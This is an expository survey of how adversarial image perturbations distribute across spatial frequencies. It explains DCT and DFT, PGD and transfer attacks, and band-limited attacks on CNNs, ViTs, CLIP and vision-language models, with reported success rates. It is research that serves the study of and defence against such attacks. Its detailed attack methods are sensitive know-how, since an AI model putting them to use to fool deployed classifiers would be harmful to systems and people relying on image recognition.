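# Why low- and mid-frequency adversarial perturbations transfer across models and survive compression

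## Spatial frequencies and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied them since about 2013, partly because they threaten systems that rely on image recognition and partly because they reveal what a classifier responds to. One way to study them is by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. A perturbation is itself an image, so it can be split into low frequencies, which are smooth, coarse patterns, and high frequencies, which are fine detail.

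Researchers have repeatedly claimed that perturbations built from the coarser patterns often fool models other than the one the attacker computed them on, and that they keep working after the image is saved as a JPEG. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) is an example of the second claim. It perturbs personal photographs to hinder their use in making deepfakes. Its perturbations have most of their energy at low and middle frequencies, and their structure is still present after both moderate and heavy JPEG compression.

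Low- and mid-frequency perturbations survive compression largely because of how JPEG rounds an image's frequencies. The claim that they transfer across models holds only under some conditions. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that low-frequency perturbations transferred better to defended models but not between undefended ones.

### Coarse and fine patterns

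Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In a photograph of an evening sky, the gradual change from a pale horizon to darker sky overhead is a very low frequency. The broad stripes of a deckchair are a middle frequency, and the weave of its canvas is a high one. The highest frequency a digital image can hold is a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels. Blurring a photograph removes the high frequencies and leaves soft blobs in roughly the right places. Removing the low frequencies leaves thin outlines and texture on flat grey. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly associate low frequencies with global structure and high frequencies with local texture.

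Spatial frequency can be measured in cycles per image, the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across the image. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles.

### The two transforms

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the coefficient of wave $k$ is

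$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}, \quad \lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N} \text{ for } k \ge 1.$$

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses this scaling. Each coefficient measures how well the row matches one wave, and is calculated by multiplying the row by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. Wave 0 is flat, and wave $k$ completes $k/2$ cycles across the row.

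Take two perturbations of an eight-pixel row. The first is a gentle ramp that changes the pixels by −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 brightness levels. The other alternates, +4, −4, +4, −4 and so on. Both change a pixel by 4 levels on average. Their coefficients are:

| Wave $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | −12.88 | 0 | −1.35 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
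| Alternating | 0 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.41 | 0 | 3.60 | 0 | 10.25 |

Wave 1 holds 99% of the ramp's energy (the sum of squares). For the alternating row, wave 7 holds 82% of the energy and wave 1 only 3%. Wave 7 does not hold all of it because its cosine swells towards the middle of the row, while the alternating pattern has the same height throughout.

For a whole image, the same operation runs along the rows and then down the columns. This produces a grid of coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner and the highest in the bottom-right. A colour image has one grid per colour channel.

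The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) does a similar job with complex-valued waves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it for an $M \times N$ image as

$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)},$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1. Each coefficient has an amplitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, its position. Papers that use the DFT usually shift the lowest frequency to the centre of the plot, so that "low" means near the middle and not near a corner.

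With the scaling above, the DCT is orthonormal, so it preserves length. The squares of the ramp's pixel changes add up to 168, and so do the squares of its coefficients. For the alternating row, both sums are 128. A limit on a perturbation's total length (an ℓ2 budget) is therefore the same in pixels and in coefficients, and we can measure the share of a perturbation's energy in each band. The same is true of the DFT above if we divide the sum of squared amplitudes by $MN$. However, the largest change to any single pixel can differ from the largest coefficient. The alternating row changes no pixel by more than 4 levels, but one of its coefficients exceeds 10.

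### Where photographs keep their energy

Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) credits this observation to two 1987 papers, one by Field and one by Burton and Moorhead, and shows it again in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) uses the DCT to show the same concentration in several standard image sets, where high-frequency amplitudes are almost negligible.

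As a rule of thumb, amplitude falls in inverse proportion to frequency. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* gives this as the general trend for natural scenes, though individual images vary and medical images can depart from it considerably. Under this rule, each octave (a doubling of frequency) holds about the same energy, because higher octaves contain more waves but each wave is weaker. A 224-pixel image has nearly seven octaves between 1 and 112 cycles. The top octave contains about three-quarters of the waves but only about a seventh of the energy, excluding average brightness.

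A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency is thus very small relative to the image at low frequencies and large relative to it at high frequencies. For this reason, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses "high" and "low" frequency as terms relative to the spectrum of natural images.

### Computing a perturbation

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ with correct label $y$, so that the classifier receives $x + \delta$. The attacker tries to maximize the model's loss $L$, which measures its error, while keeping $\delta$ within a budget $\varepsilon$. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$, while an ℓ2 budget limits the length of $\delta$ to $\varepsilon$. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 or 16/255, meaning 8 or 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The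 budget is only a rough proxy for visibility, which also depends on the perturbation's frequency. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 were plainly perceptible, although they did not much change what a person would take the picture to show.

The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction in pixel space in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, follows this gradient in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With the gradient taken afresh at each step, the update is

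$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. If a step changes a pixel by more than the budget allows, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit.

The update uses the sign of the gradient because the budget is ℓ∞. If no pixel may change by more than $\alpha$, the step that raises the loss most, to a first approximation, moves every pixel by the full $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is the gradient rescaled to length $\alpha$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single ℓ∞ step of size $\varepsilon$. The momentum iterative method, which Sharma and colleagues used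 for their transfer tests, is a variant that accumulates gradients over successive steps.

PGD became the standard partly because its results are consistent. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is empirical, so rare, stronger perturbations that gradient steps do not reach may exist.

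### Source models, target models and what the attacker knows

PGD needs the gradient of some model. The attacker computes the perturbation on this source model (or surrogate), then tries it on a target model (or victim). The perturbation transfers if it also fools the target. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the perturbation produces the intended error. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack requires one particular wrong label, which is much harder to get from a model the attacker has not seen.

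How often a perturbation fools the model it was computed on, called the source, is a poor guide to how often it fools other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that scans the image with small learned filters), with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A ten-step attack of the PGD type fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. The same perturbations fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and ViT, a transformer that processes the image as a sequence of patches, on 7.5%. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%. The ten-step attack did worse than the one-step attack on all twelve of the other targets, defended and undefended. The extra steps evidently fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50.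 Much of the research on transfer is aimed at preventing this, and one possible way is to restrict the perturbation's frequencies.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients, so the source and target can be the same model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks full access, but the term covers two different situations. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) let the attacker query the target repeatedly and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) allows no queries while the attacker is computing the perturbation, which must then work by transfer alone. Sharma and colleagues also use "black-box" in the no-queries sense, and add a grey-box setting, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a model and then tries it on the same model with a protective filter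 in front. Results on query efficiency and results on transfer measure different things, even where both papers call the attack black-box and low-frequency.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is to train on perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

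The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed perturbation of each training image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those perturbed images. In practice, training alternates between running PGD against the current model and updating the weights on the resulting images. An undefended model is trained only on ordinary images and has no protective filter in front of it.

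The protection is partial. On CIFAR-10, the model that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. The protection is also limited to the perturbations that $S$ contains and that PGD finds during training. If PGD seldom produces a certain kind of perturbation, the model is rarely trained against it, even if it lies within $S$. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason defended models remained vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

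### Confining a perturbation to a band

To restrict a perturbation to chosen frequencies, the attacker transforms it, multiplies the coefficients by a mask of ones and zeros, and transforms back:

$$\delta_{\text{band}} = D^{-1}\left(M \odot D(\delta)\right),$$

where $D$ is the DCT, $M$ the mask and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. A low-pass filter is the case in which $M$ keeps the low frequencies. One can also filter the gradient at every step, as Maiya and colleagues do. Guo and colleagues treat the low-frequency coefficients themselves as the quantities to optimise. Because the DCT is linear and orthonormal, the gradient with respect to those coefficients is simply the DCT of the pixel gradient with the high-frequency entries dropped.

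A mask also shrinks the space the attacker can search, which could itself affect the results. Sharma and colleagues controlled for this with four masks that keep the same number of coefficients: the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle set and a random set. If only the low-frequency mask helps, the smaller search space cannot be the reason.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD takes the sign of the gradient after filtering it, which can put back frequencies the filter removed. Suppose the filtered gradient of an eight-pixel row is exactly wave 1, a smooth slope from positive to negative. Its sign is a step of four +1s followed by four −1s. The DCT of that step has 82% of its energy on wave 1 and the other 18% on waves 3, 5 and 7, all of which the filter had set to zero. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in their own attack and note that their ℓ2 version, which doesn't take the sign,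 stays inside the band. Filtering after taking the sign removes the extra frequencies but can break the ℓ∞ limit. Reducing the step to its wave-1 part leaves the outermost pixels at ±1.26, beyond the limit of 1, and clipping them would add other frequencies again. The attacker can shrink the whole pattern to fit, but this weakens the perturbation. So an ℓ∞ perturbation described as low-frequency may be only mostly low-frequency, depending on where in the procedure the filter is applied.

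The papers also draw their bands differently:

| Work | Transform | Shape of the band | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | DCT of the whole image | Low: top-left square of $n \times n$ coefficients | $n$ = 32, 64, 128 or 256, out of 299 |
| Guo and colleagues | DCT of the whole image | Low: top-left square, a fraction $r$ of each side | $r$ = 1/4 to 1/32 in their query attacks |
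| Maiya and colleagues | DCT | 64 frequencies in zigzag order, diagonal by diagonal from the low corner | Low 0–32, high 33–63 |
| Yin and colleagues | DFT | Low: square of width $B$ centred on the lowest frequency | $B$ varies by experiment |
| Chen and colleagues | DFT | Low: circle of diameter $B$ around the lowest frequency | $B$ rises in steps |
| Shao and colleagues | DFT | Rings one octave wide | Low below 3.5 cycles per image, high 56–112 |

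These differences change which frequencies count as "low". At $n = 128$, the low band of Sharma and colleagues keeps about 18% of the coefficients and reaches 64 cycles per image along each axis. It includes all of the 28 to 56 cycle range that Shao and colleagues call mid-frequency, which earlier work had found people depend on to recognise objects. Guo and colleagues' band at $r = 1/8$ stops at about 14 cycles. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels across and has nothing above 16 cycles, so its "high" frequencies would count as low in a full-sized photograph.

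## Which frequencies ordinary classifiers are sensitive to

To measure which frequencies an ordinarily trained classifier is sensitive to, researchers add a wave of a single frequency to images and count the errors, remove a frequency band and check whether the model still recognises the image, or compute an adversarial perturbation and see which frequencies it contains. The results can seem contradictory, with some papers describing adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise and others denying it. Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and much of the rest comes from the images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 are more sensitive to fine detail, while models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories, are mostly more sensitive to coarser patterns.

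### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues used a test they call a Fourier heat map. They start from a wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ of length 1, whose DFT is zero everywhere except at position $(i,j)$ and its mirror image through the centre. They scale the wave to a length $v$ and either add it to the image or subtract it, at random:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}, \qquad r \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

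The test treats each colour channel independently. Each point on the map represents one wave, and its colour shows the model's error rate over many images tested with that wave.

This test adds the same wave to every image, apart from a random sign, without searching for a weakness. The map therefore measures average fragility to each pattern and provides little information about the worst case. The waves are strong, however. Yin and colleagues used an ℓ2 norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet, for pixel values from 0 to 1. If each channel receives a wave of that norm, the root-mean-square change to a pixel is about 32 of the 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. A common ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any pixel to 8 or 16 levels.

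The ordinary models, both convolutional networks, were highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. The ImageNet model classified 76% of clean images correctly, but some of these waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. At a length of 24, some reduced it to below 10%, although a person could still tell what the picture showed.

The ImageNet map shows only the central 63 × 63 square of frequencies, which reaches 31 cycles per image along each axis out of a possible 112. Much of the fragile region is therefore what other papers call low or middle frequency. Yin and colleagues also mapped the full spectrum with much stronger waves, of length 40, and found an error of at least 95% across a large area around the centre. This suggests that some coarser patterns hurt an ImageNet model more than the finest ones do.

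### What a model can learn from one band

Yin and colleagues also trained and tested ImageNet models on filtered images. Severe low-pass filtering left images that looked like blobs of colour, yet a model still classified more than 30% of them correctly. Severe high-pass filtering left images that looked almost blank until the researchers rescaled their contrast, and a model still classified 50% correctly. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so both ends of the spectrum evidently carry a lot of information about the label.

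A milder filter reduces accuracy surprisingly little. One of their ImageNet models received every image through a low-pass filter that kept a 45 × 45 square of frequencies, about 4% of the coefficients. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 76% for the ordinary model.

These networks trained on filtered images, so their accuracy shows what a network can learn from a band, which may differ from what an ordinary network uses. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 trained on normal CIFAR-10 images by filtering only the test images. Removing everything above 7 cycles per image reduced its accuracy from 94.9% to 24.9%. A second ResNet-50, trained with a penalty for sensitivity to middle and high frequencies, scored 84.4% on the same filtered images. The coarse patterns were enough to identify most of the objects,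 but the ordinary model had not learned to classify images from those patterns alone.

The ordinary model did better on larger photographs. On 25 ImageNet categories at 224 × 224 pixels, removing the top two-thirds or so of the frequency range (everything above 37 cycles) lowered its accuracy only from 84.6% to 77.2%. A cut-off at 20 cycles lowered it to 54.2%.

### Where an unrestricted attack puts its energy

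PGD can use any frequency, so the spectrum of its perturbations is another measure of sensitivity. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image, kept the perturbations that caused an error, and averaged their DFT amplitudes. For the ordinary model, the spectrum was roughly flat, with about as much amplitude at low frequencies as at high ones. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found nearly the same thing on CIFAR-10 using a gradient attack designed to transfer. These perturbations are high-frequency only in the sense that a larger share of their amplitude is at high frequencies than in a photograph.

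A flat spectrum can also appear to rise with frequency, depending on how the energy is added up. Many papers reduce the two-dimensional spectrum to a curve by grouping the coefficients into rings around the lowest frequency. The outer rings contain more coefficients, so summing the energy in each ring produces a steadily rising curve even when the perturbation's spectrum is flat. On a 224-pixel image, ignoring the corners of the grid, such a perturbation would have three-quarters of its energy between 56 and 112 cycles and only about 0.1% below 3.5 cycles. Averaging the energy within each ring instead produces a level line.

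Shao and colleagues recently trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories, attacked it with PGD at a budget of 4/255, and found that the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high end. Their results section says they summed power over rings of frequencies, but their methods section says they averaged it. Averaging would mean the perturbations really were stronger at high frequencies, whereas summing could produce the same rise from a flat spectrum, because the outer rings contain more frequencies. The sign step in ℓ∞ PGD does not explain the rise, since ℓ2 PGD gave a very similar profile.

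Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial images differ from natural ones mainly in the middle and high frequencies. They used four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures.

### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that the answer depends on the dataset. Their first measurement uses gradients. They take the model's highest output score $y_{\max}$, compute how it changes with each pixel of the perturbation, and apply the DCT:

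$$D\left(\nabla_\delta\, y_{\max}\right).$$

A large coefficient means that a small change at that frequency affects the score a lot. In maps of these coefficients, averaged over the validation images for ResNet-18 models under PGD attack, the large values lay towards the high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and in the low-to-middle range on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The published maps use histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the colour scale, so they show which frequencies have the largest coefficients but not how much larger they are.

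In a second, more direct measurement, they confined the attack to one of 64 frequencies at a time and recorded the model's accuracy each time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two datasets. Attacks on higher frequencies did more damage only for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Attacks on wider bands, using a version of AutoAttack (a stronger, automated set of attacks), showed the same trends.

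Because of the sign step, the perturbations were not fully confined to the intended frequencies. For a wave that varies both across and down the image, the step moves about a third of the energy to other frequencies. Some of the damage from a "low-frequency" attack on ImageNet may therefore come from higher frequencies.

In a third experiment, which used no attacks, Maiya and colleagues removed a random share of the frequencies in one band from the training images, then tested the models on normal images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. These figures measure accuracy on clean images, but they are consistent with the attack results.

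Maiya and colleagues then checked whether something other than the dataset could explain the contrast. They repeated the gradient measurement on VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and saw the same trends. Because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, they also shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training, and saw similar behaviour. An ℓ2 attack, which avoids the sign step, gave similar gradient maps. They did not report an ℓ2 version of the single-frequency attacks, so leakage remains a weakness in those attacks. The published version, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023), kept the conclusion that the frequencies depend on the dataset.

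Krishnamachari and colleagues reached a similar result independently. They applied the DFT to the input gradient and measured the share of its power in each ring:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{P_{\text{total}}} \sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2.$$

Here $F$ is the transformed gradient, $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the lowest frequency, rounded to a whole number, and $P_{\text{total}}$ excludes average brightness. The results are averages over 1,000 validation images per dataset. Ordinary CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies. ImageNet models were sensitive to a broad range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, though the shape varied with the architecture.

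Each point on these curves sums the power over a ring of frequencies, and higher-frequency rings contain more waves, so even a flat gradient spectrum would produce a peak near the high end. The CIFAR-10 curve is therefore compatible with the flat perturbation spectrum that Yin and colleagues found, and any true preference for fine detail there could be modest. The ImageNet curve peaks in the middle and then falls while the rings keep growing, so the power per wave must fall faster than the number of waves rises. This decline in sensitivity towards the finest detail fits the bias towards low and middle frequencies that Maiya and colleagues reported.

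Krishnamachari and colleagues also compared these curves with the spectra of PGD perturbations and found a close match. This is expected because PGD builds its perturbation from the input gradient, so the gradient and perturbation spectra are not really separate evidence. The heat maps are more independent because they involve no gradient.

### House numbers against small photographs

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size as well as content. Comparing CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, removes the size difference because both use 32 × 32 pixel images. Bernhard and colleagues made heat maps for both datasets with waves of length 4, counting each model's errors on 1,000 test images it had classified correctly. Both models were sensitive to low-frequency waves. The CIFAR-10 model was also sensitive to high-frequency waves, but the SVHN model was not sensitive to high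 or very high frequencies.

They then filtered the test images. As a low-pass filter became stricter, the SVHN model kept its accuracy much longer than the CIFAR-10 model. Under a high-pass filter, the SVHN model lost accuracy sooner. The useful information in SVHN's house numbers is apparently at low frequencies, while in CIFAR-10 it is spread across a wider range.

Image size cannot explain this difference, and it persists when both models have the same architecture. Bernhard and colleagues used a VGG-style network for SVHN and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, but Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset. The SVHN model's gradient was still strongest at low frequencies and the CIFAR-10 model's at high ones. When they added single-wave noise, the SVHN model made most of its errors at low to middle frequencies and the CIFAR-10 model at middle to high.

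The low-frequency peak on SVHN is strong evidence of sensitivity to low frequencies. Each ring's value is a sum over its waves, and the lowest rings contain very few, so each of those waves must matter a great deal to produce the peak.

### How adversarial noise came to be called high-frequency

Maiya and colleagues trace the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to the fact that people usually cannot see them. Researchers reasoned that an invisible change must consist of fine detail. Defences that blurred images or saved them as JPEGs had some early success, which seemed to confirm the idea. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the idea is closest to true.

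However, whether a perturbation is visible does not reliably indicate its frequency. Maiya and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 in their ImageNet attacks and found that low-frequency perturbations were imperceptible on the dataset's larger images. The low-frequency perturbations that Sharma and colleagues used were stronger and could be seen.

The success of blurring is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a blur defeats a perturbation, that perturbation needed the frequencies the blur removed, but the attacker may have put energy there only because nothing discouraged it. Yin and colleagues point out that the ordinary model is not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who searches among the low frequencies, which blurring leaves largely intact, should find errors easily.

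Maiya and colleagues argue that removing the low frequencies from a perturbed image is not a reliable test of whether the perturbation needs them, because low frequencies also carry much of the information about the label. If a high-pass filter reduces a photograph of a dog to faint outlines and the model then classifies it as a cat, the perturbation may have caused the error, or the filter may have removed what the model needed to recognize the dog. Confining the attack to a frequency band avoids this problem because the filter is applied only to the perturbation, leaving the photograph intact.

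### Newer models

The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also appears in a transformer. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) computed PGD perturbations and averaged their DFT amplitudes coefficient by coefficient. An ordinary ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models in the comparison, one of which was adversarially trained. Huang and colleagues rescaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so these results compare the shapes of the spectra, not their overall strength.

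The strongest recent case for high-frequency sensitivity comes from tests on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied increasingly strict low-pass filters to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tracked CLIP's internal representation of each. As the middle and high frequencies disappeared, the representations changed gradually for clean pictures and pictures with random noise, but abruptly for adversarial pictures. Like the blurring defences, this test shows which frequencies an unrestricted attack had perturbed.

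A further experiment used PGD, confined to one frequency band at a time, to maximize the change in CLIP's representation. Attacks on low bands, such as 0–30, had little effect at perturbation budgets below 4/255. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns on the image.

Nie and colleagues also report that about 90% of the gradient's energy lies in the middle and high bands for every version of CLIP they tested. But if the low band ends at 30 cycles on a 224-pixel image, it contains only about 6% of the coefficients, so a gradient spread evenly across all frequencies would have about 94% of its energy in the middle and high bands. The number of coefficients may also affect the confined attacks, because a ring further from the centre of the spectrum contains more waves for the attacker to combine.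 Maiya and colleagues compared single frequencies, so their attacks did not have this imbalance. The difference could explain part of the conflict between the two results, although CLIP's training data and method also differ from those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

At a larger budget, the gap between bands can almost disappear. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 400 samples at 8/255. PGD succeeded on 79% of the samples with low frequencies and 82% with high ones. This is compatible with the CLIP result, where the low bands looked safest at small budgets, but the models and filters differed.

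*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well two sizes of InternVL 3, an open vision-language model, detect faint patterns at each frequency. It then adds random noise confined to one frequency band at a time, with the same root-mean-square strength each time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies the model detected best. The paper calls this noise adversarial, but nobody optimised it against the model, so the result is closer to a heat map of noise sensitivity than to an attack.

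## How data and architecture set those sensitivities

The training images influence which frequencies an ordinarily trained classifier is sensitive to, because some frequencies are more useful than others for telling the classes apart. The architecture may also influence this by making some patterns easier to learn. Experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed suggest that the images set the broad pattern of sensitivity and the architecture shifts it.

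### A classifier with two frequency bands

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how fine detail can dominate a perturbation even when it is no more informative than coarse patterns. Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, a low-frequency coefficient and a high-frequency one, and belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. In band $k$, the coefficient $x_k$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, independently of the other band. The best classifier picks the class that makes the image more likely. The log-likelihoods of the two classes differ in each band by

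$$-\frac{(x_k-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \frac{(x_k+\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2} = \frac{2\mu_k x_k}{\sigma_k^2},$$

so the classifier should weight each band by $w_k = \mu_k/\sigma_k^2$, add the results and take the sign. This is a simple case of a classifier that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed for normally distributed data.

Photographs have much less energy at high frequencies, so let both the class difference and the spread be ten times smaller in the high band:

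| | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean $\mu_k$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance $\sigma_k^2$ | 4 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy using this band alone | 84% | 84% |
| Weight $w_k$ | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share of the worst perturbation's energy | 1% | 99% |
| Distance from class mean to boundary, moving in this band only | 4 | 0.4 |

The bands are equally informative, and using both raises accuracy to 92%. But to use the faint high-frequency band, the classifier has to amplify it, which also amplifies an attacker's changes there. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against the weights, $\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, w/\lVert w\rVert$, and 99% of its energy is high-frequency. At length 0.4, it reduces accuracy to about 50%. An attacker restricted to the low band would need a perturbation ten times longer to move an average image to the boundary.

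The weight equals $(\mu_k/\sigma_k)/\sigma_k$, the band's informativeness divided by its spread. If every frequency in a photograph were equally informative and amplitude were inversely proportional to frequency, the weights would be proportional to frequency. For a model to be most sensitive to coarser patterns, as ImageNet models mostly are, fine detail would have to be much less informative. For example, reducing the high-band mean from 0.2 to 0.01 lowers that band's weight to 0.25 and puts 80% of the perturbation's energy in the low band.

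The toy model simplifies both images and networks. Real high-frequency bands contain many more waves than low ones. A neural network's gradient changes from image to image, while this classifier's weights are fixed. The model also treats the bands as independent, although an edge in a photograph depends on waves of many frequencies lining up. Finally, it assumes that training finds the ideal weights, although architecture and training settings can both make training favor some kinds of solution over others.

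### Convolution and small filters

Convolution handles each frequency separately. Sliding a filter across an image multiplies each wave in the image by some factor but does not turn it into a different wave, as long as the filter wraps around at the edges. In a stack of linear convolutions, these factors multiply. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) shows that such a stack is most sensitive to a single Fourier wave, provided no layer shrinks the image. In a fully connected network, each unit has its own weight for every pixel, so the architecture does not make the network handle frequencies separately.

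Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argued in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that convolution with small filters also pushes a network towards high frequencies. They start from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about which solution gradient descent tends towards when many different weights of a linear network fit the same training images. Let $\beta$ be the single linear map that the whole network computes and $\hat\beta$ its DFT. Gradient descent favours a small $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ in fully connected networks of any depth, and a small $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}$ in convolutional networks with $L$ layers whose filters are as wide as the image.

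With two layers, this second quantity is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Two coefficients of 1 have a sum of 2, while a single coefficient of 1.41 has the same energy but a smaller sum. Training therefore favours a few strong frequencies over many weak ones, and does so more strongly as depth increases. The theorem does not establish whether those frequencies are low or high.

The push towards higher frequencies is supposed to come from filter size. Practical networks use filters only a few pixels wide, and the uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis implies that a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over a wide range of frequencies. A small filter tuned to the lowest frequencies therefore also responds to higher ones. For example, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on a 32-pixel row still passes half the amplitude at 8 cycles, midway up the spectrum.

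The 2020 proof that this carries over to a whole network has a gap. It relies on an inequality under which the low-frequency share of a stack of layers can't exceed the product of the layers' shares. Applying the blur twice is a counterexample, because it raises the share of the filter's energy below 8 cycles from 90% to 98%, while the inequality allows at most 81%. Several small filters in a row can act like one wide filter, so the support for the hypothesis comes from experiments.

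In the main experiments, Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD at 8/255. They measured how spread out each perturbation's spectrum was by summing the absolute values of its DFT coefficients. For linear networks with three hidden layers, the sum averaged 265 with full-width convolutions, 504 with fully connected layers and 550 with small filters. Full-width convolution produced the sparsest spectra, as predicted, while the small-filter spectra were broad and extended into the high frequencies.

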